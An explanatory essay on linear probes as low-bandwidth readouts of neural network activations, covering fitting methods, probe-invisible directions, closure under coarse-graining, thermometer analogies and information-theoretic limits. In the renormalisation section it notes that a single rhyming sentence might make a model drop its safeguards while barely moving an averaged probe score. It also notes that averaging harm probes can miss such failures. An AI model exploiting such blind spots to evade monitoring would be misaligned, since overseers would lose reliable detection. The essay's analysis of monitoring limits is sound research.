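# Linear probes as coarse measurements of a neural network: what small readouts can and cannot reveal about its computation

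## What does a linear probe read, and how much does it leave out?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text or image from the numbers inside a neural network that is processing it. The property might be whether a sentence is true, what part of speech a word is, or whether a request is harmful. Researchers fit the probe after the network has been trained, and they leave the network unchanged. The probe outputs a single score or a yes or no. It is one kind of readout, which is any function that turns a network's internal state into a smaller output that a person or program can use. It is a low-bandwidth readout because its output takes far fewer bits than the internal state. Probes take little compute to fit and run, which explains much of their popularity. It is less clear what people can conclude from them about the network's computation, and this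 depends on what information a probe uses and what it discards.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step (the "MLP") then transforms each token's vector on its own. The numbers the network produces at one layer while processing one input are its activations. "Activation" can mean a single number or the whole vector,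 which is written h below.

A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that twenty layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. Two of its observations matter for probes. First, every layer takes in the stream through weighted sums, apart from a normalisation step. Second, the stream has no privileged axes, so rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 1,207th number in the vector therefore need not mean anything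 by itself, and a direction, which mixes many of the numbers, is the more natural thing to look for.

### The probe and where it came from

A linear probe measures how far an activation vector extends along one direction. It has one weight for each activation, plus a constant:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here d is the width of the network, the number of activations in h. If s exceeds a threshold, usually zero, the answer is yes. A probe that chooses among several options has a weight vector for each and picks the option with the highest score. Scoring a whole text requires combining the scores of its tokens, and the simplest rule in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is to average them.

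The method came from neuroscience. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace it to studies in the 2000s that trained classifiers to decode what a person was looking at from their brain activity. Several groups applied it to artificial networks in the mid-2010s, including Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they proposed thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points at once. They fitted probes at many depths of an image classifier, ResNet-50, to identify the object in the picture. The error fell from 99% on raw pixels to 31% at the deepest block they probed, rarely rising from one depth to the next.

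Researchers usually expect a weighted sum of activations to be informative because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode many concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Known counterexamples contradict the strong form, but the weak form is hard to refute.

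People also defend linear probes because they approximate what the next layer could extract. That seems roughly right, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most layer-to-layer transformations are nonlinear, so a linear probe may understate what the rest of the network can extract.

### Fitting the weights

To collect data for fitting a probe, the researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs the network on hundreds or thousands of texts, and saves h for each. The choice of position matters. For true and false statements, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses the vector at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, because swapping activations there had a large effect on whether the model labeled the statement true.

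Then each vector needs a label, and the choice of label can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%.

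Two common methods find w from labelled vectors. The simpler one, difference of class means, subtracts the average of the vectors labelled no from the average of those labelled yes, and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference of means depends only on the two class centres, while logistic regression optimises the classification of every training example.

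A made-up network of width three shows how much the two can differ. Suppose it stores truth along the first axis, as +1 or −1. It also stores whether the wording is formal, which is unrelated to truth, as +2 or −2 times the vector (1, 1, 0). The third coordinate is noise, +1 or −1. This gives eight equally common activation vectors, four for true statements and four for false ones.

| Statement | Activation h | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score (up to scale) |
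|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2, ±1) | 6 | 1 |
| True, casual | (−1, −2, ±1) | −2 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2, ±1) | 2 | −1 |
| False, casual | (−3, −2, ±1) | −6 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so the difference of means is w = (2, 0, 0), which lies exactly along the axis where truth is stored. But formality also affects the first number, and more strongly than truth does, so with the threshold at zero this probe classifies four of the eight correctly. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, here (1, −1, 0). This direction classifies all eight correctly because subtracting the second number cancels the formality, but it is 45 degrees away from the direction where truth is stored. *The Geometry of Truth* makes this argument for real networks and offers a correction, which multiplies the difference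 of means by the inverse of the covariance within the classes. In the toy case (after a tiny adjustment that makes the matrix invertible), the corrected direction is again (1, −1, 0).

Probe directions diverge even more in real networks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory system and user instructions, and fitted probes to predict which one the model would follow. At the best layer for each method, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the corrected difference. The directions themselves were far from parallel. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel), the plain and corrected differences averaged 0.02 across layers, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions in a space of that width. Even the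 corrected difference and logistic regression averaged only 0.30, although *The Geometry of Truth* proves that they are identical given unlimited data and equally shaped classes. It would therefore be rash to call any of these *the* direction in which the network represents the outcome.

Logistic regression is a more elaborate way to fit a probe than difference of means, but it does not always predict better. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two on medical questions and finds small differences in performance almost everywhere. The exception is one altered style of writing, where difference of means predicts better in all four models. A plausible reason is that logistic regression learns weights that cancel the interference in its training texts, and the cancellation fails when the interference changes.

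The last step, testing the probe on examples not used to fit it, is essential because a probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. That is enough to reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples in general position, even one made by coin flips, so a perfect score on the training data may mean nothing. A common split is 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. As a further check, Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the labels and refitted, and accuracy dropped to just under 0.50. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores also inflates a probe's reported accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which involved 7,744 fitted classifiers, avoids this by fixing the settings in advance and reporting every layer.

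### Scoring a probe

A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold. In the toy example, moving the threshold for the difference of means from 0 to −4 raises accuracy from 50% to 75% without changing the weights. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The toy probe correctly ranks 12 of the 16 pairs of a true and a false statement, so its AUROC is 0.75 whatever the threshold. A probe with a high AUROC can still have low accuracy if its threshold is poorly chosen.

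When the property is a quantity, such as a date or a latitude, the usual measure is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0. If the probe's squared error is larger than the constant guess's, R² is negative and can no longer be read as a share, and it has no lower limit. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, report an R² of −18.3 for a nonlinear probe whose chosen terms no longer suited the data after a change of coordinates. Its squared error was about nineteen times that of the constant guess.

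### The size of the state

Our example model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit activations. Llama 3.1 8B has the same depth and width, according to the table of open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), and so does the 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025).

| What one stores | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, one token, one layer | 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 |
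| Residual stream, 1,000 tokens, 32 layers | 65,536 × 1,000 × 32 ≈ 2.1 billion |
| Answer of one yes-or-no probe | 1 |

These figures are storage sizes, and nobody has measured that much information in the activations. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, since each only adds to the last, and activations do not range freely over all the values that 16 bits allow. How much information a readout can carry, in the technical sense, is a separate calculation. Still, a probe that answers a yes-or-no question about a 1,000-token text outputs one bit, while the stored state takes up about two billion bits.

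### Probe-invisible directions

Geometry describes the loss more precisely than storage does. The logistic probe in the toy example has weights (1, −1, 0). Adding any multiple of (0, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 0) to an activation vector leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends only on the vector's component along (1, −1, 0), which is one dimension out of three.

A direction v is probe-invisible for a set of probes with weight vectors w₁, …, w_k if w_i·v = 0 for every probe. Moving the activations h along v then leaves every reading unchanged, because w_i·(h + cv) + b_i = w_i·h + b_i for any number c. Lee and Kondor define the probe-invisible subspace as the set of all such directions, which is the null space of the matrix W whose rows are the weight vectors. If the k weight vectors are linearly independent, this subspace has d − k dimensions, where d is the network's width. In a network of width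 4,096, one probe leaves 4,095 dimensions free to change, and a hundred independent probes leave 3,996.

Two probes whose directions nearly coincide still count as independent, but Lee and Kondor note that the second barely widens what the set can detect. A similar limit applies to probes with several possible answers. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that a linear probe choosing among K options depends on at most K − 1 directions, so a probe that picks out one of eleven positions uses at most ten of the thousand or more dimensions available. These counts assume that one keeps the exact scores. Reducing a score to yes or no also discards every change that doesn't cross the threshold.

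Counting the dimensions that the probes leave out does not show how much those dimensions matter to the network. Later layers apply their own weights, which need not align with w, so they may depend heavily on a direction the probes don't measure. Or the network's activations may never vary along that direction in practice, in which case ignoring it loses no information.

### Readable, computed, used

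When a probe scores well, people often treat three different claims as one. The first is that the property can be read, meaning that a readout of a stated kind predicts it from the activations on new examples. A good held-out score directly supports this claim, at least for the layer and the kind of data tested.

The second is that the network computed the property, meaning that its layers derived it from the input. A probe's ability to read the property is weak evidence for that. Ivanova and colleagues illustrate this with what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier could recognise objects from the retina's signals, although the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In the study of conflicting instructions, the difference-of-means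 probe reached 0.81, barely better than the 0.80 reached by a classifier given no activations, only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the prompts.

The third claim is that the network uses the property, so changing the property's encoding would change the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe would read those just as well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses probes to recover the carries in arithmetic problems from the activations, but does not claim that the decoded direction controls anything the model then writes.

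## How far does the comparison with measuring a physical system hold?

Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes with thermometers holds in at least one way, since both reduce a very large internal state to one number. Physicists can explain why temperature is useful. Together with a few other quantities, it predicts what the system will do next. A probe can score well on held-out examples even if its output doesn't help predict what the network will do next.

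### Coarse-graining and closure

The microstate of a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule. Its macrostate is a short list of bulk quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume. Many microstates share each macrostate. For example, reversing every molecule's velocity changes the microstate but not the temperature. Coarse-graining means mapping microstates to macrostates in this many-to-one way. A linear probe does the same to a network's activations, because activation vectors that differ only in directions orthogonal to the probe's weights get the same score.

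Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, compare microscopic and macroscopic descriptions of a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and knowing it exactly still leaves 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits of uncertainty about the microstate a nanosecond later. The internal energy, the only bulk quantity still free to fluctuate, takes 33.3 bits to specify, and knowing it leaves only 4.4 bits of uncertainty about its value a millisecond later.

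Temperature can also be predicted without knowing anything about individual atoms. If two identical copper blocks at 20 °C and 80 °C touch, and no heat escapes, both end up close to 50 °C. This property is called closure. A coarse-graining is closed if its present summary state is enough to predict its next one.

A system with four states shows how closure can hold or fail. The states are numbered 0 to 3, and each step follows the rule x → x + 1 (mod 4), so 3 goes back to 0. One observer records only whether the state is even or odd. Another records only whether it is in group A ({0,1}) or group B ({2,3}).

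| State now | State next | Parity, now → next | Group, now → next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even → odd | A → A |
| 1 | 2 | odd → even | A → B |
| 2 | 3 | even → odd | B → B |
| 3 | 0 | odd → even | B → A |

Parity is closed because even states always lead to odd ones, and odd to even. The grouping is not closed, because the system stays in A from state 0 but leaves it from state 1. An observer who knows only "A" therefore cannot predict the next reading. Keeping the previous reading as well would fix the prediction, but the observer would then be tracking all four states. Both observers record one bit, so closure depends on which bit they record.

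In symbols, let F be the system's step and Π the map from microstates to summary states. The coarse-graining is closed if there is a rule G for the summary states such that

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x)) for every microstate x.

Equivalently, any two microstates with the same summary must have the same summary one step later. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, uses this equation to decide whether a physical device carries out an abstract computation or merely has states that an observer can label. Closure is easy to achieve with an uninformative summary. Shalizi and Moore point out that one could lump every microstate into a single macrostate and correctly predict that the system will remain in it.

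### Which kind of grouping does a probe make?

In a network, a natural step is from one layer to the next. The toy network of width three illustrates both outcomes. Its logistic probe has weights (1, −1, 0), so the score is the first number minus the second. The vectors (3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, −1) both score 1, so the probe classifies both as "true".

If the next layer adds the score itself to the first number, every score doubles, whatever else the vector contains, and the reading is closed. If the layer instead adds twice the third number to the first, the two vectors become (5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, −1), and the same probe scores them 3 and −1. Two activations with identical readings at one layer then have readings of opposite sign at the next, because the third number, which the probe ignores, has changed the first, which the probe uses.

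If a layer only multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix M, the next score is w·(Mh), which equals (Mᵀw)·h. The present score, w·h, therefore determines the next one exactly when Mᵀw is a multiple of w. With several probes, the present scores determine the next ones exactly when M maps every vector that scores zero on all the probes to another vector that does. Closure is harder to achieve in real layers because the MLP is nonlinear and attention brings in the vectors of earlier tokens, so the microstate has to include those vectors too.

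Fitting a probe does not favour closure. Logistic regression and the difference of means use only labels and activations from one layer, so neither takes account of what the next layer does. A researcher could test for closure by measuring how well the score at layer 12 predicts the score at layer 13, and how much the full activation vector improves the prediction. A good result would not show that later layers respond to the direction. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring scores will tend to agree either way.

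Without such a test, it is safer to assume that a probe is like the grouping {0,1} and {2,3}, which shows which half of the states the system is in. That grouping is perfectly accurate about the present state, and a labelled test set checks only that kind of accuracy. Barez and colleagues similarly class decodability as a relatively coarse-grained, correlational claim, weaker than a causal claim about the computation.

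### Thermometers and human labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, compares a good interpretability tool to a thermometer. He thinks a neural network trained to reproduce people's reports of how hot things feel to the touch would be far less useful to science than a thermometer. A thermometer's reading is useful because it predicts what happens when objects touch: if X reads higher than Y, X cools and Y warms, in a very wide range of settings. In his view, most of the value came from noticing that one number per object could predict such things. An interpretability tool would be like a thermometer if someone could apply it to part of a network and get a simple output that reliably predicts something across many contexts.

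Wentworth was criticising proposals to train networks on researchers' written explanations of what parts of a network do. The argument also applies to probes, because a probe is trained to reproduce labels, and people often supply those labels.

Critics replied that some quantities exist only in people's judgement. Asking people is the right way to measure how hot bathwater feels, for example, and their answers can agree closely. Similarly, reviewers' labels seem to be the right standard for a probe meant to predict whether a company's reviewers would call a request harmful. Another critic doubted that alignment can be measured like weight, which physicists understand through known laws. This critic also expected measures of less natural quantities to be easier to game. Wentworth answered that the argument was not about measuring alignment in particular, and that people discover which quantities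 are natural to measure rather than choose them.

One reply in support of Wentworth is that it is hard to know what human reports measure, and therefore hard to know how an imitation of them will behave in unfamiliar cases. This is a serious problem for probes even when the labels are beyond dispute, because people use probes mostly on inputs that nobody has labelled.

The argument also doesn't fully fit the history of thermometry, because people evidently used thermometers long before they had settled what the instrument measured. *Measurement, quantification and reduction* (ezyang, 2011) notes that the thermometer dates from the 16th century, but the modern standard for measuring temperature took centuries to establish. A probe that rests on no known regularity today could still help someone find one.

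Shalizi and Moore's account helps separate what an observer chooses from what an observer discovers. The observer starts with the quantities they can measure and care about. If those quantities do not predict their own future, the observer moves to the coarsest refinement that does, and each starting set has exactly one. Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", although each question has a definite answer. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields it was exposed to in the past, so the current field alone is not enough to predict the response. Adding the magnet's current magnetisation removes the need for the history. The observer chose to ask about the response to a field, but the physics determined that the description also needed the magnetisation.

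On this account, a human label such as "harmful" is a legitimate starting point. The network determines what else a predictive description needs, and we cannot find that out by adding more labels of the same kind.

An observer can also record differences that don't affect how a system behaves. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals line up along an axis but have no front or back end. Any record of which way they "point" along that axis would be random, and merging the opposite readings would lose no predictive power. Similarly, a probe may separate activations that have the same effect on every later layer.

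### Closure in physical devices and in training

Besides closure in the equation above, Dehghani requires the groups of microstates in a physical computer to be separated by more than twice the measurement uncertainty, so that noise cannot carry the system from one group to another. A probe's threshold does not guarantee this gap. With a threshold of zero, for example, a probe gives opposite answers for activations that score 0.01 and −0.01, even though the activations can be almost identical.

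Dehghani's strictest condition concerns what happens to the readout. The main example is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath. Each bounce makes a wave, the waves steer later bounces, and so the bath holds a fading record of the droplet's path. Experimenters who shifted the bounce by half a cycle relative to the waves made the droplet retrace its path and erase the record. Dehghani still does not count the droplet as an autonomous computer, because the experimenters triggered the shift and nothing inside the apparatus did. The readout has to change what the system does next, and "a threshold computed offline is not enough". (Dehghani keeps the word "closure" for this stricter condition.)

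An ordinary probe runs offline. Researchers compute a score from a copy of the network's activations and compare it with a threshold, and the network does not use the result.

A second paper, *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), proves when closure holds for neural networks during training. It does not cover the forward pass, the single run that turns an input into an output. The paper treats the network's weights as the microstate and each small adjustment of the weights as a step. A probe reads activations that change while the weights stay fixed, so the theorems don't apply directly to probes, but the paper's examples show how a summary can fail and what is needed to repair it.

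The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and w, whose output is u = a·w. Training pushes the output towards 2 by reducing the error ½(u − 2)². Start one network at a = 1, w = 1 and another at a = 2, w = ½. Both output exactly 1. But the output changes at the rate

du/dt = (a² + w²)(2 − u),

which is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second. Two networks that look the same from outside are about to behave differently, so the output alone is not closed. Adding the quantity K = a² + w² to the summary closes it, since K changes at the rate 4u(2 − u), which depends only on u. Unfortunately the summary (u, K) now has two numbers, and so did the original network. Closure has brought no saving.

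The comparison holds in Wang and colleagues' larger example, where a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters trains on three inputs. Fifteen averages over its neurons are enough to predict its outputs throughout training, with an error of around 10⁻¹³. The result holds only as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs. It also relies on ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it extends to the smoother types common in language models.

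The fifteen averages determine only the outputs for the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a smooth summary that reproduces such a network's output for every possible input needs at least two numbers per neuron. For this network, that is 480 numbers, two-thirds of the parameter count. How far one can compress the network depends heavily on the range of inputs for which one wants to predict its output.

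### Renormalisation and the problem of narrow failures

Wang and colleagues derived their fifteen averages from the equations of one small network. Some researchers hope to borrow a more general method from physics, called renormalisation. For example, a magnet can be modelled as a grid of tiny spins that each point up or down. A physicist replaces each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin, then adjusts the interaction strengths so that the coarser model still gives the right large-scale measurements. Repeating these steps strengthens some interactions and weakens others. Physicists call the ones that weaken "irrelevant" and can leave them out of the large-scale description.

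In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose developing such methods for neural networks. *Renormalization Redux*, a forum essay, looks to quantum field theory for a similar framework, and *Fruit of Preterition* describes interpretability itself as a search for the right macro-variables of a trained network. Greenspan and colleagues most want separation of scales. Their strongest version of it guarantees that changes confined to the discarded part of the network's state cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. A probe gives no such guarantee about its invisible directions.

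The proposal is only a research agenda so far. In a magnet, distance determines which spins belong in the same block, but networks have no agreed equivalent. One could group neighbouring tokens, or inputs that the network treats as similar, and the results might differ. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. They expect rigorous guarantees to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they accept that even a good large-scale description of a network might need many dimensions.

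Critics of the physics approach object that averages miss narrow failures. A single rhyming sentence might get a model to drop its safeguards while barely changing a quantity averaged over millions of internal numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a reason to take this objection seriously. A gas is easy to describe in bulk because its molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts every component of a network individually to fit a complicated body of text. A network can still have global properties that make the small details unnecessary, but researchers have to demonstrate them case by case.

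The objection clearly applies to probes that average over a text, like the simple linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, ten tokens score +5 and the other 990 score −0.1. The average is (50 − 99)/1,000 = −0.049, so with a threshold of zero the probe classifies the text as negative, even though ten tokens scored strongly positive. The objection applies less to a probe on a single token, which gives different activations different weights and so can respond strongly to a small, specific change along its direction. But a failure that doesn't change the activations along that direction doesn't change the score, and only a bound of the kind that Greenspan and colleagues seek would rule out serious harm from such a failure.

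### Where a network differs from a gas or a brain

Probing resembles brain imaging more than it resembles thermometry. Keller and Eisenmann describe linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which fits linear classifiers to scans from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small blocks, typically of 27 cubic millimetres, and each reading reflects the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Because the scanner itself does this averaging, no later analysis of the scan can distinguish two patterns of activity within a block that have the same average.

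Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, so any loss of detail comes from the probe, and a second probe on the same activations can recover what the first one discarded. Unlike a poor scan, which may reflect the limits of the scanner, a poor probe result can only reflect the network or the researcher's choices, such as the layer, the labels and the type of probe.

But complete records do not make a system easy to understand. Shalizi and Moore give the example of cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to a fixed rule. Someone simulating one knows its exact state and rule but may still find it very hard to say what it will do or why. They argue that understanding comes from deliberately discarding most of the detail. Someone studying a neural network is in the same position and is free to choose which details to discard.

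Researchers can also repeat a network's computation, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, by giving it the same input and random choices. They can therefore take any number of readings of a single state, or find two inputs with equal probe scores and compare how later layers process them. Nobody can return a litre of gas to an earlier microstate, so repeated measurements of a gas measure different microstates, and closure is much harder to test in a gas than in a network.

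A probe reads a copy of a network's activations, so it does not disturb the network, whereas a cold thermometer takes a little heat from the tea it measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that most authors define measurement as an interaction with a concrete system that aims to represent aspects of it in abstract terms. A probe clearly represents aspects of the network, but the interaction between them goes only one way.

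The comparison holds only while the network stays fixed. Someone who retrains a network to make a property easier to read is no longer measuring the original network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), which studies networks trained on physical systems, makes a similar point in its subtitle, "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics". The paper also requires a single linear probe for all time steps. A probe whose weights changed from step to step might fit the physics better, but some of the improvement could come from the probe's flexibility.

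A thermometer relies on a material that responds to heat, so its reading is tied to something with physical effects. A probe can use any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, including one that correlates with the label but has no effect on the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that this happens systematically: probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to favour features that fail tests by intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the activations. Unlike a thermometer, then, a probe needs a separate check that what it reads has any effect. The paper checks this by copying an activation's coordinate along the probe's direction from one input into another and recording how much the output changes.

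The last difference is in how the measured quantity is defined. Thermometers can use the expansion of a liquid, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, and people accept that they all measure temperature because their readings agree, up to calibration and noise. Only the labels define a probe's target, and many different probes can match the same labels about equally well. Žliobaitė (2026) shows the problem in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* with two linear models that learned to estimate air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors. On later data they did about equally well by the usual standards of error, calibration and tolerance of noise, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

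The gap was only a few tenths of a degree. Žliobaitė also chose the sensor sets so that the two models would rely on different evidence, so the experiment shows that such disagreement can happen, but not how often. With physical instruments, a disagreement that depends on the quantity being measured counts as a failure of measurement, whatever the average error. Žliobaitė recommends training several models and checking whether they agree. The same check takes little compute for probes. It should compare their scores on the same inputs, including inputs unlike the training examples, because two probes can point in different directions and still give the same scores.

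## How many bits can a readout carry?

A yes-or-no probe's answer takes one bit to store, but it usually conveys less than one bit of information about the property. Information, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, measures how much the answer reduces someone's uncertainty.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. If a property T holds in a share p of cases, its entropy in bits is

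H(T) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is one half, as with a fair coin, and falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes easier to guess. The mutual information between T and a reading R is the entropy that the reading removes on average:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T | R) is the entropy that remains after the reading. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Before the reading, the uncertainty about each statement is 1 bit. Afterwards, the probe has a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The probe therefore conveys 0.53 bits per statement. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies, and for a property that holds in only 1% of cases.

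| Share classified correctly in each class | Bits per case if T holds in 50% of cases | Bits per case if T holds in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.025 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.037 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.060 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.081 |

For the rare property, even a perfect probe conveys only 0.08 bits per case on average, because that is all the uncertainty there is to remove. Its "yes", which comes once in a hundred cases, conveys 6.6 bits, while its "no" conveys 0.0145 bits. A probe can therefore be very useful as an alarm even though it conveys very little on average. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a probe that always answers "no" conveys nothing but is still right 99% of the time.

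A readout with K possible outputs carries at most log₂ K bits about anything, and no readout carries more information about a variable T than its entropy, H(T). A paragraph of text can carry far more bits about a network's state than a yes-or-no probe can, but neither can carry more than one bit about whether a given statement is true.

A threshold can destroy information that the exact score preserves. In the toy network of width three, the difference-of-means probe gave true statements scores of 6 and −2, and false statements scores of 2 and −6. With the threshold at zero, it classifies half of the true statements and half of the false ones as true, so its answer carries 0 bits. Moving the threshold to −4 raises this to 0.31 bits. The exact score carries the full bit, because anyone who knows which scores go with which class can use it to tell true from false every time.

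### Processing a reading further

Someone who has only a probe's score might hope to get more out of it with cleverer analysis. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on this. If someone computes Z from the reading R alone, then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; R)

Averaging the scores, applying a threshold to them or feeding them into another neural network cannot add information about the state. Any further information the analyst has about the state must come from another source.

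Which of two readouts is more useful depends on how they are used as well as how many bits they carry. Suppose that half of all requests to a chatbot are harmful. Probe A flags every harmful request and 20% of the harmless ones. Probe B flags 80% of the harmful requests and no harmless ones. Both convey 0.61 bits per request. A company would probably prefer A if it sends flagged requests to a human reviewer, and B if it blocks them automatically.

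In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proposed a stricter comparison. One readout is at least as informative as another if someone could simulate the second using only readings from the first, by merging them or adding random errors. Blackwell proved that this is possible exactly when a user of the first readout can expect to do at least as well as a user of the second in any decision, however much each mistake matters. Neither A nor B can be simulated from the other, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank either one above the other.

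If one readout can imitate another, it conveys at least as many bits as the other. But a readout can convey at least as many bits as another for every possible mix of cases and still be unable to imitate it, as *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) notes. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) found an example in which merging some of the states before the measurement produces a readout that is better for a certain decision than the original, although it never conveys more bits. Merging the readings afterwards, as a probe's threshold does, cannot have this effect.

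### Why the presence of information says little

The inequality also applies inside the network. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot hold more information about a property of a text than the text itself does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that they hold exactly as much if every sentence produces different activations. In that case, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, and since recovering it cannot add information, the activations must already contain all of it. Under this condition, the amount of information about grammar in a sentence's activations depends only on the language, not on the network.

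Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's average cross-entropy loss on new examples, measured in bits, is at least H(T | R). Subtracting this loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound.

They tested this on BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages. The part of speech of an English word has an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of it unexplained. A probe on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever the context, left 0.39 bits. But in six of the languages, fastText did as well as BERT or slightly better. BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's vectors, because the activations in principle determine the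 word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes had too little training data to learn to extract all of that information.

The assumption that different texts produce different activations has since been proved for the kind of transformer that generates text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show that any two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. They treat the distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's weights. In a smooth enough network, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random initial weights have probability zero of falling in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They also show that a finite number of ordinary training steps does not move the weights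 into that set.

In a comparison of about 5 billion pairs of prompts, no two prompts had the same vector. An algorithm also recovered prompts from their activations by working through each prompt in order, trying candidates for the next token until the resulting activations matched the recorded ones. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from one layer of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

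The theorem assumes activations of unlimited precision, but a vector in the example model has only 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a single vector cannot distinguish all sequences of more than about 3,900 tokens. The recovery algorithm also needs the vectors at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

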